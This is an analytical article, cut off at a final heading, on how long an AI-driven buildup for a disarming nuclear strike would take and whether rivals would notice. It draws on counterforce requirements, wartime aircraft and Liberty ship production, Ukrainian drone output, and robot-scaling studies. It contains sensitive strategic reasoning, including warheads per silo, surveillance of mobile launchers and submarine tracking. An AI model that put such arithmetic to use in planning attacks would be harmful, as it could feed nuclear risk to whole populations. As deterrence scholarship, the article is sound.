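# How long an AI-driven buildup for a disarming nuclear strike would take, and whether rivals would see it in time

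## What a disarming attack requires, and why time and visibility matter

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. It depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after suffering a nuclear attack. As long as two rivals both have this capability, neither can start a nuclear war without expecting ruin. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) treat this as central to why the United States and the Soviet Union never went to total war.

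A disarming strike is an attack meant to destroy or disable so much of a rival's nuclear force that it cannot retaliate seriously. Planners call this counterforce targeting, which means aiming at military forces rather than cities. Nobody has attempted a disarming strike on a nuclear-armed state. Artificial intelligence has revived interest in the idea because it might make the necessary sensors, vehicles, missiles and defences much cheaper and quicker to design and build. Whether a rival would notice the buildup in time to respond depends on factories, launch schedules and intelligence services.

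The political scientist Daryl Press thinks nuclear forces are becoming more vulnerable, but in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* he gives three physical reasons why they have been so hard to destroy. Nuclear weapons are small, so they are easy to hide. Each does so much damage that an attacker has to find nearly all of them. Missile defences let some missiles through, so a weapon that survives the attack will probably reach its target.

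### How each kind of force survives

Large nuclear powers spread their weapons over several kinds of launcher. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia has about 892 warheads deployed on land-based missiles, 704 on submarine missiles and 200 at bomber bases. An attacker has to deal with every group in the same few minutes, using different equipment for each.

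A silo is a reinforced shaft that protects a missile from anything but a very near hit. The United States spreads its Minuteman III missiles over 450 silos, according to the Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent*. The silos' locations are known, but an attacker has to aim at each one separately. Crews also keep silo missiles ready to fire within minutes, which makes it possible to launch on warning, meaning after sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads land.

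To destroy silos, an attacker needs many accurate warheads that arrive quickly. Accuracy has improved considerably. Press estimates that the chance of two Minuteman warheads destroying a Russian silo was about 79% in 1985 and is 96% today, which lowers the expected number of survivors among 100 silos from 21 to 4. If the misses are independent, a third warhead on each silo would bring that number below one, using 300 warheads in total. Arriving in time is harder, since a land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between continents. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, suggests firing from submarines on flattened trajectories, which would cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes.

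Mobile launchers are trucks that carry and fire nuclear missiles. Russia and China have them, but the United States, Britain and France do not. The trucks are easy to destroy once found, so they survive by moving, including at night, and by hiding under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. If a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour goes unseen for half an hour, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position. That circle covers more than 1,200 square kilometres, though roads limit where in it the truck can be. Doubling the time out of view quadruples the area. The attacker must either cover the area with warheads or close the gap in surveillance. Closing the gap would take a large fleet of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites, which can make images day or night and through cloud, along with software that picks trucks out of the images and a link that sends their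 positions to the missiles.

Missile submarines (SSBNs) are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar and nearly all radio, so navies mostly have to listen for the boats, which are built to be very quiet. The United States has 14, each carrying 20 missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. An attacker who missed one boat would still face a force larger than some countries' whole arsenals. Finding them might take microphones on the seabed, or satellites that detect the faint wake a submerged boat leaves on the surface. A satellite gives only a brief glimpse, so the attacker would also want uncrewed underwater vehicles, steered remotely or by software, to follow each boat, and a weapon close enough to sink it on command.

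Meeting these requirements may be possible in principle. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, argues that American efforts to track submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War worked better than most analysts believe.

Bombers on the ground are soft targets at known airfields, but crews can take off on warning, scatter to other airfields or, in a crisis, stay in the air. An attacker would need missiles fast enough to hit the bombers before they took off, and air defences to stop any that escaped.

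Some weapons would probably survive all this, so the attacker also needs missile defences. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, counts only 44 interceptors in the present American system, each with a 55% chance of a hit. Firing four at each incoming warhead gives about a 96% chance of stopping it, but eleven warheads would use up the whole stock. Pimpale proposes putting around 100,000 interceptors in orbit. Even those would not stop a bomb delivered by torpedo or smuggled in by lorry.

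Cyberattacks on the rival's command system could delay retaliation, but probably not for long. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed. Russia reportedly keeps a semi-automatic system, Perimeter, for the same situation.

How much of this equipment the attacker needs depends heavily on the target's state of alert. In peacetime, most mobile launchers sit in their garages, bombers stand on their airfields and only a few submarines are at sea. Analysts in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimated that China has about 28 launchers for its DF-41 missile by counting the garages at their bases. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that China also stores nearly all of its roughly 620 warheads apart from the launchers. Pimpale therefore considers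 a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible version, since it needs far less tracking. It is also the easiest version to spoil if the target becomes suspicious, because the target can disperse its forces, moving them out of known bases so that they are harder to find and hit together. The attacker would then face the search that a surprise attack was meant to avoid.

### How sure an attacker has to be

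A disarming strike succeeds only if every part of it does, so the probabilities of success multiply. Suppose ten submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one, independently of the others. The chance of sinking all ten is about 60%, and the attacker must also destroy the missiles on trucks and in silos.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, gives a simple condition for when a first strike would pay:

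$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Here π is the probability that the strike disarms the rival, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the cost of making the attempt. V\* is the value of success at which the attacker breaks even. With I set to zero for simplicity, V\* is about 1% of D when π is 99%, 11% when π is 90%, and equal to D when π is 50%.

The defender therefore only needs to reduce the attacker's confidence. If decoys, a few more trucks or a new patrol pattern cut the attacker's estimated chance of success from 99% to 90%, the prize needed to justify an attack becomes eleven times larger, even if every sensor still works. The attacker also has trouble knowing its own odds. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed a chapter to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, stresses that nobody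 can test such an operation, and that a simulation is only as good as its assumptions. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* adds that AI also helps the defender hide, through better decoys and false signals, so a lead may be brief and hard to measure.

The formula assumes that a government loses nothing by waiting. But a leader who expects to be struck anyway will accept worse odds, and Fearon thinks mutual fear in a crisis is more likely to lead to a first strike than cold calculation. The formula also makes no distinction between degrees of failure. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, published in March 2026. Winter-Levy described a school of thought, long reflected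 in American policy, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that held this view could consider its buildup finished much sooner.

Press notes that nearly all nuclear states have built their forces so that retaliation is assured, although some theorists expect even a small chance of retaliation to deter. Such states have reason to start responding well before a rival gets near a 99% chance of disarming them.

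### The argument from time and visibility

The idea that slow, visible preparations would leave time for an answer is older than the present interest in AI. The Cato Institute (2013) wrote that no adversary could destroy all American missile submarines, and that "there would be time to adjust if that changed." Applied to an AI-driven buildup, the argument has six premises:

1. A disarming capability needs a great deal of new hardware, and better software alone will not supply it.
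2. The hardware takes years to build and deploy, even with AI.
3. Rivals can see it.
4. Rivals will read it correctly, and not take it for ordinary modernisation or a civilian project.
5. Rivals can respond before it is finished.
6. The response restores their ability to retaliate.

Much of this comes down to a comparison of times. A response is in time if

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{interpret}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{carry out}} < T_{\text{buildup}}$$

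The buildup time runs from the attacker's decision to seek a disarming capability until that capability is ready for use, with crews trained and the parts working together. Some of that time passes before the rival first notices something (detection) and understands what it has noticed (interpretation). The rest is the warning time. The response time is how long the rival takes to decide on countermeasures and put them in place. The rival can respond in time if its response time is shorter than the warning time.

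If rivals need more time to respond than their warning gives them, there is a window of vulnerability, when the attacker's new capability works and the rivals' countermeasures are not yet ready. In a hypothetical case, a buildup lasts six years. Rivals take two years to notice it and another year to agree on what it is, which leaves three years of warning. If their response takes four years, the window lasts one year.

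How much AI reduces warning time depends on which stage of the buildup it shortens. Outsiders can rarely see design work. If AI cuts two years from design alone, the buildup ends two years earlier, but visible construction also starts two years earlier, so the warning time hardly changes. Faster manufacture and deployment would shorten the warning time directly. If a state can get what it needs by analysing existing data better, there may be little construction to see.

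Meeting the condition once may not be enough, because the attacker can respond to the countermeasures. If the defender deploys decoys, for example, the attacker can build sensors that distinguish them from real targets. The comparison must then be repeated with new times for both sides.

### Where the main authors stand

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive. In their view, that depends on how many months or years AI progress takes to produce a military advantage, compared with how long threatened states take to adapt. Many countermeasures are low-tech, so a state can keep its deterrent without matching the leader's AI. They worry most about a very fast advance or a government that reacts slowly, either of which could leave a state vulnerable for a time. They think construction on the scale of ocean-wide sensor networks would give more warning than a sudden improvement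 in how a state processes the intelligence it already collects. Winter-Levy also expects the attacker's institutions to be slow, because armed forces take much longer to test and absorb a technology than laboratories take to invent it.

Fearon is more confident, and his argument depends less on timing. He thinks even artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, is unlikely to make an attacker highly confident of success against a state with well-arranged nuclear forces. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and the defender can always add decoys or find another way to deliver a bomb. If he is right, a quick and secret buildup would still leave the attacker unsure. But he allows that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against unchanged forces, and that the speed of countermeasures would depend on politics and organisation.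 Timing therefore still matters for any state whose forces are not already well arranged.

Pimpale, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that a large AI lead could defeat deterrence. On this account, a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. The key measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar of the other side's spending. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender cannot keep up. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, building more missiles no longer helps the rival. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, and estimates that a state would have a usable capability two to five years after gaining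 a sufficient lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner goes further, arguing in a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive.

Pimpale's argument is stronger on cost than on speed, though, because a satellite that costs a tenth as much still needs a rocket and a launch date. Pimpale has a better answer to Fearon's point about untested systems. The leading state might never have to strike, because it could build in the open and demand concessions from a rival that no longer trusted its own deterrent. The defender would then face uncertainty too, since it could not be sure that its surviving missiles would get through.

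## How fast states have expanded weapons production in wartime

The length of a buildup depends heavily on how soon factories can start producing weapons and how quickly they can then raise output. No state has mass-produced the equipment for a disarming strike, so the best evidence comes from wars in which governments put arms production ahead of almost everything else. The American aircraft programme of the Second World War is the largest such case with good yearly figures, and one of the fastest.

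### American aircraft output, 1939 to 1944

American factories built 2,141 military aircraft in 1939, fewer than Japan, Germany or Britain. In 1944 they built 96,318, more than those three countries put together. The yearly totals below come from *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces. The doubling times follow from the formula

$$T_2 = 12 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(N_{\text{this year}}/N_{\text{last year}})}$$

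which gives the number of months output would take to double if it kept growing at that year's pace.

| Year | Military aircraft | Airframe weight (million pounds) | Doubling time by number (months) | Doubling time by weight (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | – | – | – |
| 1940 | 6,028 | 25 | 8 | – |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 90 | 7 | 6 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 315 | 9 | 7 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 759 | 14 | 9 |
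| 1944 | 96,318 | 1,101 | 73 | 22 |

Between 1940 and 1944, the number of aircraft built each year doubled about every 12 months. Total weight is a better measure of output, because the average plane roughly tripled in weight as factories shifted from trainers to bombers. By weight, output doubled about every nine months. Heavy bomber production grew fastest, from 61 in 1940 to 16,045 in 1944, doubling every six months from a very small base.

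When the starting figure is small, changing it can noticeably alter the estimated doubling time. Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* gives only 921 warplanes for 1939. Using that number cuts the average doubling time for 1939 to 1944 from eleven months to nine.

The other powers were also fighting for survival, but their output grew much more slowly. Over the same five years, Japan's output doubled every 23 months, Germany's every 27 and Britain's every 35. US output grew faster partly because the country had unusual advantages. It had started rearming later, which left it more room to grow, and it had the world's largest car industry and factories that enemy bombers could not reach.

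### Where the time went

On 16 May 1940, as German armies advanced through France, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes. William Knudsen, the General Motors president whom Roosevelt put in charge of production, warned that building them would take two and a half years, according to *Production Planning and Organization*, another chapter of the official history. He was nearly right, since the sum of the monthly deliveries in *Aircraft and Equipment*, a statistical record of the Army Air Forces, passed 50,000 in August 1942, 27 months after Roosevelt's call.

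Even that depended on a head start from Britain and France, which had been ordering American aircraft since 1938 and paying for larger factories to build them. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, from the same history, estimates that their money brought the American peak in production forward by as much as a year.

A dispute over contract terms caused the first delay. In June 1940 Congress cut the permitted profit on aircraft from 12% to 8% of cost. Manufacturers, who already feared being left with useless factories after a short emergency, refused to sign contracts. Seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had ordered only 33. The dispute lasted until early October, when Congress replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and let firms write off the cost of new plants over five years.

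Construction and tooling took much longer. On average, a new assembly plant produced its first acceptable plane 18 months after building work began and reached full operation after 31 months. Including the five months lost over contracts, the total was three years, and the plant delivered nothing for nearly two-thirds of that time. *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*, published by the USO, a charity for American troops, reports that Knudsen expected something similar, with 18 months to get the tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output.

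When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, none of the new US combat-plane factories authorised after June 1940 had produced any aircraft. Production relied on existing factories through the first year of the war. Enlarging an existing factory and bringing it up to its new production schedule took about 21 months, compared with about 31 months for a factory built on an empty site.

Shortages of equipment delayed factories more than construction did. The Army Air Forces spent 61% of its plant money on machinery and 35% on buildings. Converting a car-engine factory to make aircraft engines took about as long as building a new engine plant, 23 months, because toolmakers needed that long to make the special machinery. The aircraft company Martin expected to have all the machine tools for its Omaha plant by 1 January 1942, but had half of them by then.

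Machine tools were the main shortage until the end of 1942, then aluminium until the summer of 1943. Skilled workers and managers were scarce throughout. The industry's floor space grew from 13 million square feet in January 1940 to 175 million in December 1943, more than it could use. In December 1942, four new bomber plants were running at a fifth of capacity or less.

Ford's Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan shows that experience in one industry can be of little help at first in another. Henry Ford had said he could make 1,000 planes a day. Construction began in spring 1941, and the plant delivered 24 B-24 bombers in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. By the end of 1943 it had completed less than a fifth of the B-24s it would eventually build, not counting kits shipped for assembly elsewhere.

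Ford's methods needed a fixed design, but the government kept changing the B-24, and each change meant costly work on the assembly line. According to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a museum history, critics called the plant "Will it Run." In September 1943 army officials seriously suggested taking over its management. Monthly output peaked at 428 B-24s in August 1944, more than three years after construction began. By then the plant was producing airframes at half the peak rate of the whole German industry, and the government was about to cut its B-24 orders because it wanted the newer B-29.

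The production surge also relied on existing designs. Engineers had started work on all twelve of the main American combat aircraft by January 1941, eleven months before the country entered the war. The five aircraft begun after 1938 took an average of about three years to go from the start of design to the 500th plane. The P-51 fighter took two years and the B-29 took four. The B-29's prototype first flew 27 months after design began, so better design tools might have saved a good deal of time on it. They would have helped much less with a bomber like the B-24, which had flown before Ford's factory existed.

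Delivered planes also did not always add to the fighting force. In March 1941 the Air Corps' main combat command had 543 combat aircraft but considered only 38 of them fit for modern war. The government had pressed manufacturers for complete planes and neglected spare parts, and by that summer the Air Corps was using about a fifth of its new planes for parts. Output figures could likewise overstate readiness for a disarming strike, in which nearly everything has to work at once.

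### How much producers learn as they build

Manufacturers usually need less labour for each unit as they make more of them. The experience curve describes this as a fixed percentage saving with each doubling of cumulative output, meaning the total number built so far. If the first unit takes $h_1$ hours and each doubling saves a share $r$, the $n$th unit takes

$$h_n = h_1\,n^{-b}, \qquad b = -\log_2(1-r)$$

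The standard example is the Liberty ship, a simple cargo vessel that sixteen American yards built in large numbers from 1941. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, gives detailed figures for the Calship yard in Los Angeles. Its first Liberty ship took 1,735,000 hours of labour and its last, the 336th, took 475,000. Going from 1 to 336 is about 8.4 doublings, so the saving per doubling was

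$$r = 1 - \left(\frac{475}{1735}\right)^{1/8.4} \approx 14\%$$

On that curve, the second ship takes about 1.49 million hours, the fourth 1.27 million, the eighth 1.09 million and the 64th 690,000. An earlier analysis that Thompson cites found savings of 12% to 24% per doubling across the yards.

Building time fell even further, from 273 days for Calship's first ship to 31 for its fastest, and from 253 days to 20 at the Oregon yard. A yard in Richmond, California, finished one ship in seven days as a publicity stunt, but its next fastest took 25. Calship needed about 13 months from breaking ground to deliver its first ship, and about 30 months to reach its record speed, close to the 31 months that aircraft plants needed to reach full operation.

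Producers get large savings from the curve only if they build many copies. Building sixteen large seabed sensor stations would involve four doublings and, at Calship's rate, cut the labour for each station by 46%. Building thousands of identical satellites would involve many more doublings.

Thompson doubts that practice explains much of the increase in the speed of Liberty ship construction. The Calship yard kept buying bigger cranes and more welding equipment, and it made about two-thirds of its investment after the government had approved the original yard. Workers built the first ships while the yard was unfinished, so those ships took unusually long to build, which made the later improvement look larger. Quality also fell. Pay schemes rewarded fast work, supervision was poor, and more than a tenth of the Liberty ships developed fractures.

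After allowing for these causes, the 1997 paper found that learning explained almost none of the gain. The published version, Thompson (2001), concluded more mildly that estimates of learning depend heavily on how researchers count capital, and that part of the gain came from letting quality fall. If equipment mattered more than practice, a state could speed up production by buying that equipment at the start, but it would have to pay for it and install it before knowing exactly what it needed.

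### Drones, shells and missiles since 2022

The war in Ukraine shows how much production speed depends on the product. Ukraine made at most a few thousand drones in 2022. In December 2023, President Zelensky promised a million in 2024, which many people doubted. By July 2026, according to Zelensky, Ukraine was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*).

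If Ukraine made only as many drones in 2024 as it had promised, its output then doubled about every seven months. Ukrainian officials have since put the 2024 total at about 2.2 million, which would make the doubling time eleven months. Both rates are close to that of American aircraft production in the 1940s. The figures come from the Ukrainian government and count a small quadcopter the same as a long-range attack drone. Money seems to limit output more than factory capacity does. Ukraine says it could make 20 million drones a year if its allies paid for them, according to the Czech news report *Vyrobíme 20 milionů dronů ročně, když spojenci pomohou, slibují Ukrajinci* (Novinky, 2026).

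Russia has reported even faster growth. President Putin said in September 2024 that the country had made about 140,000 drones in 2023 and would make ten times as many in 2024. He later put the 2024 total at more than 1.5 million. These figures imply a doubling time of under four months, though again the starting point was low and the figures are the government's own.

Production of artillery shells grew more slowly. American output of the standard 155-millimetre shell rose from about 14,000 a month in early 2022 to about 40,000 a month in 2025, doubling roughly every two years. Production of air-defence missiles grew more slowly still. Lockheed Martin delivered about 620 of its most advanced Patriot interceptors in 2025, up from 500 the year before. Growth was slower partly because the United States was not itself at war, but much of the difference is due to the kinds of weapons being made.

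Small attack drones use motors, batteries, cameras and circuit boards that civilian factories, mostly in China, already make in huge numbers. Assemblers need workbenches and soldering irons, so a new workshop can open in weeks, whereas an aircraft plant once took 18 months to build and tool. The army loses little if a few drones in a batch fail.

Shell makers need heavy presses to forge the steel bodies and special plants, built well away from other buildings, to fill them with explosive. An air-defence missile needs a rocket motor, a radar seeker and long testing, and some of its parts may have only one approved supplier.

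Producing most of the equipment for a disarming strike would be more like producing missiles than drones. Interceptors need precise guidance, and underwater vehicles that follow submarines need quiet propulsion and sensitive listening gear. A state could build this equipment as quickly as drones only if its engineers found a way to use parts that civilian industry already produces in bulk.

### Whether total war sets an upper bound

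No peacetime government is likely to give a weapons programme the priority that aircraft had after Pearl Harbor. The Army Air Forces ordered builders to work around the clock and paid the extra cost. The government stopped passenger-car production after 31 January 1942, and by June the car industry was using two-thirds of its machine tools for war work. Before the attack, car makers had refused for 18 months to convert their factories unless all their competitors did the same. A state that wanted to arm secretly could not close its car industry without alerting every rival.

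The American aircraft programme never reached its physical limit. Growth slowed in 1944 because the government had enough aircraft and cut its orders. The doubling times also partly reflect changes of plan, since Washington raised its targets repeatedly between 1940 and 1942, and each increase started another round of factory building. At the wartime average of nine months per doubling, going from ten units a year to ten thousand would take seven and a half years. A government that knew what it wanted from the start could order all the factories at once and have them at full output in about three years, if it could get enough machine tools.

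Most of the growth came from adding workers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944), employment rose from under 100,000 in January 1940 to about 2.1 million in late 1943. The airframe weight produced per worker rose less than fivefold between January 1941 and May 1944. Firms had to find and train the new workers and the managers to direct them. According to a study quoted in *The Production Record*, the time needed to build up management was one of the main limits on the expansion.

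Preparing the drawings also took time. Ford's staff turned about 7,500 B-24 drawings into more than 20,000 that workers new to aircraft could follow. Software could now do much of that, and robots might reduce the need to recruit workers, although the robots would have to be built first. The 1940s record is therefore a poor guide to how quickly drafting and recruitment could be done now.

Modern weapons, however, are harder to make than a B-24, and fewer companies supply their parts. Dependence on a few suppliers was already a problem in 1940, when two companies made nearly all the shock absorbers for American landing gear and held all the patents. Officials had to press the industry to accept new suppliers. Car makers could help build aircraft engines because these were similar enough to car engines for their engineers to learn the work, but they would be much less help in making radar seekers.

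Testing adds a further delay, only part of which shows up in the wartime figures. Crews found many of the B-29's faults by flying it in combat, and special centres modified planes after they left the factory. An attacker planning a disarming strike would have no earlier battles to reveal such faults, so it would need to test more before it could trust the equipment.

The wartime record makes the fastest forecasts look demanding, though it does not set a firm upper bound on how quickly production can expand. Pimpale's shortest estimate, two years from gaining a sufficient AI lead to having a usable capability, is seven months less than the average American aircraft factory needed to reach full operation, even with the support of a country at war. Meeting that estimate would require AI to speed up construction and toolmaking, or the attacker to have suitable factories already.

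## How far AI and robots could speed up arms production

Wartime manufacturers lost most of their time to building factories, making tools and training workers. AI could shorten all three. Software could design the product and the production line, and direct the people working on it. Robots could take over the physical work, and if they also built more robots, the size of the workforce would eventually no longer limit production. Estimates of the resulting growth range from output doubling every few days to doubling every three years, mainly because they are based on very different assumptions about the amount of automation.

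### Three stages of faster production

The highest estimates come from Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note in which Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up in three stages.

In the first, people still do the physical work but AI directs them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that software could watch and advise them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three factors. The best workers in a firm produce up to twice as much as the average worker, the top firms produce about three times as much as the average firm, and office workers displaced by AI might double the manual workforce. The product is twelve, which they round down to ten.

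Multiplying the factors probably counts some gains twice, since a top firm may do well because it already has the best workers. It may also own better machines, which advice cannot supply. Many weapons have only one manufacturer, so there are no weaker firms to bring up to its level. The first two factors alone imply a sixfold rise in output per worker, but in the American aircraft industry it rose less than fivefold between 1941 and 1944, even with new plants and machinery.

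In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and robot-run factories make the parts for more robots and factories. One of Davidson and Hadshar's two estimates of the first doubling time uses figures for American manufacturers, which owned about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value that year. If all of that value went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that time by a factor of two to four.

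The other method asks how soon a robot would pay for itself. Suppose a robot costs $100,000, runs day and night, and works twice as fast as a labourer who earns $40,000 a year. It would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. But robot makers would also need new factories, which are expensive to build quickly, so the authors raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year, because AI would do the engineering and management that robot makers now pay people to do.

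The paper describes its work as rough, and its figures vary. The main text estimates that the first doubling would take about a year, but the appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

Later doublings of the robot stock should be quicker, because robots get cheaper to make with practice. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the stock. If the growth rate doubles after every three, and the first doubling of the stock takes a year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the next three take nine months. The stock grows 512-fold in just over five years, compared with nine years at a constant rate.

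The third stage relies on tiny machines that copy themselves within days or weeks. The evidence for that speed comes from biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Nobody has built such machines, so they are a weak basis for estimating how long a weapons programme would take.

### What input-output tables imply

Comparing all manufacturing capital with all manufacturing output groups bakeries with machine-tool plants, though bakeries can't help equip another factory. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) avoids this problem by using input-output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, would include electricity, ore and machining. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry owns. American military planners adopted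 the method early in the Cold War to study how quickly industry could remobilise.

The calculation is easiest to follow for an economy with a single industry. Let $a$ be the share of output that the industry uses up as inputs, $d$ the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and $k$ the value of the equipment needed for each dollar of yearly output. If everything left over becomes new equipment, the growth rate is

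$$g = \frac{1-a-d}{k}$$

and the doubling time is $\ln 2/g$. With invented values of $a = 0.4$, $d = 0.1$ and $k = 1$, growth is 0.5 a year and output doubles in about 17 months. Running the same machines for twice as many hours halves $k$, which cuts the doubling time to about eight months.

For many industries, the single numbers become matrices:

$$x = Ax + Dx + gKx$$

Here $x$ lists each industry's output, $A$ gives the inputs it uses up, $D$ gives the equipment it must replace, and $K$ gives the equipment it needs for production. The solution gives the fastest rate at which all industries can grow together, and how large each must be relative to the others.

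*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first of Binder's technical papers on the subject, calculates how fast output could double across 398 American industries, using tables from 2017. It adds two industries, one making robots and one supplying computing. Binder assumes that machines replace all human labour, that a robot body costs $30,000, and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. After allowing for construction delays and poorer ores, output doubles every 9 to 14 months, depending on how many hours factories run. If people consume part of the output, the range becomes 14 to 26 months.

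The cost of robots has surprisingly little effect on how fast output grows. Before those allowances, and at present working hours, output doubles in about 15 months. If robots cost ten times as much and need ten times the computing, it still doubles in just over two years. The main limit on growth is ordinary capital such as power stations, steelworks and buildings.

These rates apply only once the economy has the right mix of industries, and today's has too many shops and too few machine-tool makers. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models this change and finds that, with realistic construction delays and saving rates, energy output takes four to five years to double the first time and about half as long the second. Saving more than about 70% of income brings no further gain, because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster.

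A weapons programme might avoid part of this wait. In Binder's model, output of machinery and primary metals doubles within months, because present American output is small compared with what rapid growth would require. A state that wanted missiles more than general growth could divert that output to making them early on.

Doing so would reduce what it could produce later, however, because a missile, unlike a machine tool, can't help make anything else. Binder notes that over a long enough period, the quickest way to maximise almost any product is to expand general industry first and switch to the product near the end. By this reasoning, a state seeking the largest arsenal would build few weapons for several years, and for much of that time its rivals would see an industrial boom.

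The calculation is also of little use for identifying particular bottlenecks. Readers of the first paper objected that advanced chips come from a very complex industry with long lead times, and that extra money might not speed it up. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital needed, but acknowledged that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector. The same could be true of guidance systems and rocket motors, because an industry's average doesn't show how scarce its scarcest part is. A note introducing a repost of Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, accepts that the analysis shows such growth is possible but says it reveals very little about how likely that growth is. Binder also assumes AI that can do any cognitive job, and the article describes current systems as far from that.

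### How fast robot makers can expand

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) starts from existing factories. This study for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI and its inputs, assumes that humans run the expansion and that robots do little to build other robots. It estimates recent output as follows.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output, 2022–2025 |
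|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |

In Epoch's data, yearly robot sales double about every three years on average. That is three times Forethought's doubling time, but Forethought estimates how fast the stock of robots could grow if robots made more of themselves, while Epoch tracks sales in today's market. Output of robotic arms grows slowly because the market is mature, so its growth rate is a poor guide to how fast factories could make them in an emergency. The growth rate for humanoids is misleadingly high because it starts from a few hundred machines that customers bought mostly for research or publicity.

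Denain and Rivière estimated the effect of urgent demand from how much growth accelerated in wartime industries and in drone production for Ukraine. Similar accelerations would shorten the doubling time to between 10 and 16 months for drones, robot arms and wheeled robots, and to between five and eight months for four-legged robots.

A simple example shows how much the doubling time matters. Growing a fleet from $N_0$ to $N_1$ takes

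$$T = T_2 \times \log_2\frac{N_1}{N_0}$$

where $T_2$ is the doubling time. Going from 1,000 underwater vehicles to 100,000 is a hundredfold increase, or about 6.6 doublings. That takes 20 years if the fleet doubles every three years, 6.6 years if it doubles every year, and 20 months if it doubles every three months. At 10 to 16 months, the range for mature robots under urgent demand, it takes between five and a half and nine years.

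A state that already has 10,000 vehicles needs only half as many doublings. A government that built all its factories at once could skip the doublings. Plants making 33,000 vehicles a year would complete the order in three years, plus the time needed to build and equip the plants.

The time needed to build a factory depends heavily on the country. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. The average American aircraft plant in the 1940s took more than twice as long to deliver its first plane. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory would take six to nine months in China if money were not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing Western car plant could take six to ten months if the new product were similar enough to a car.

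The scarcest parts of a humanoid robot are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about three million planetary reducers, one important type, each year, and a humanoid needs six. If all of them went into humanoids, manufacturers could make about 500,000 robots a year, some thirty times the 2025 output. Reducers need accurate machining but no clean rooms, so their makers can expand production. If urgent demand began at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They find 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

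Even the present limit is fairly high for an arms programme. Binder estimates that one robot running almost continuously could replace about four full-time workers. At that rate, 500,000 robots could do the work of two million people, about as many as the American aircraft industry employed at its wartime peak. It would be harder to make robots good enough for the work than to get enough of them. If they were good enough, the attacker would probably run short of specialised weapon parts before it ran short of factory labour.

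### Cheaper design and paperwork

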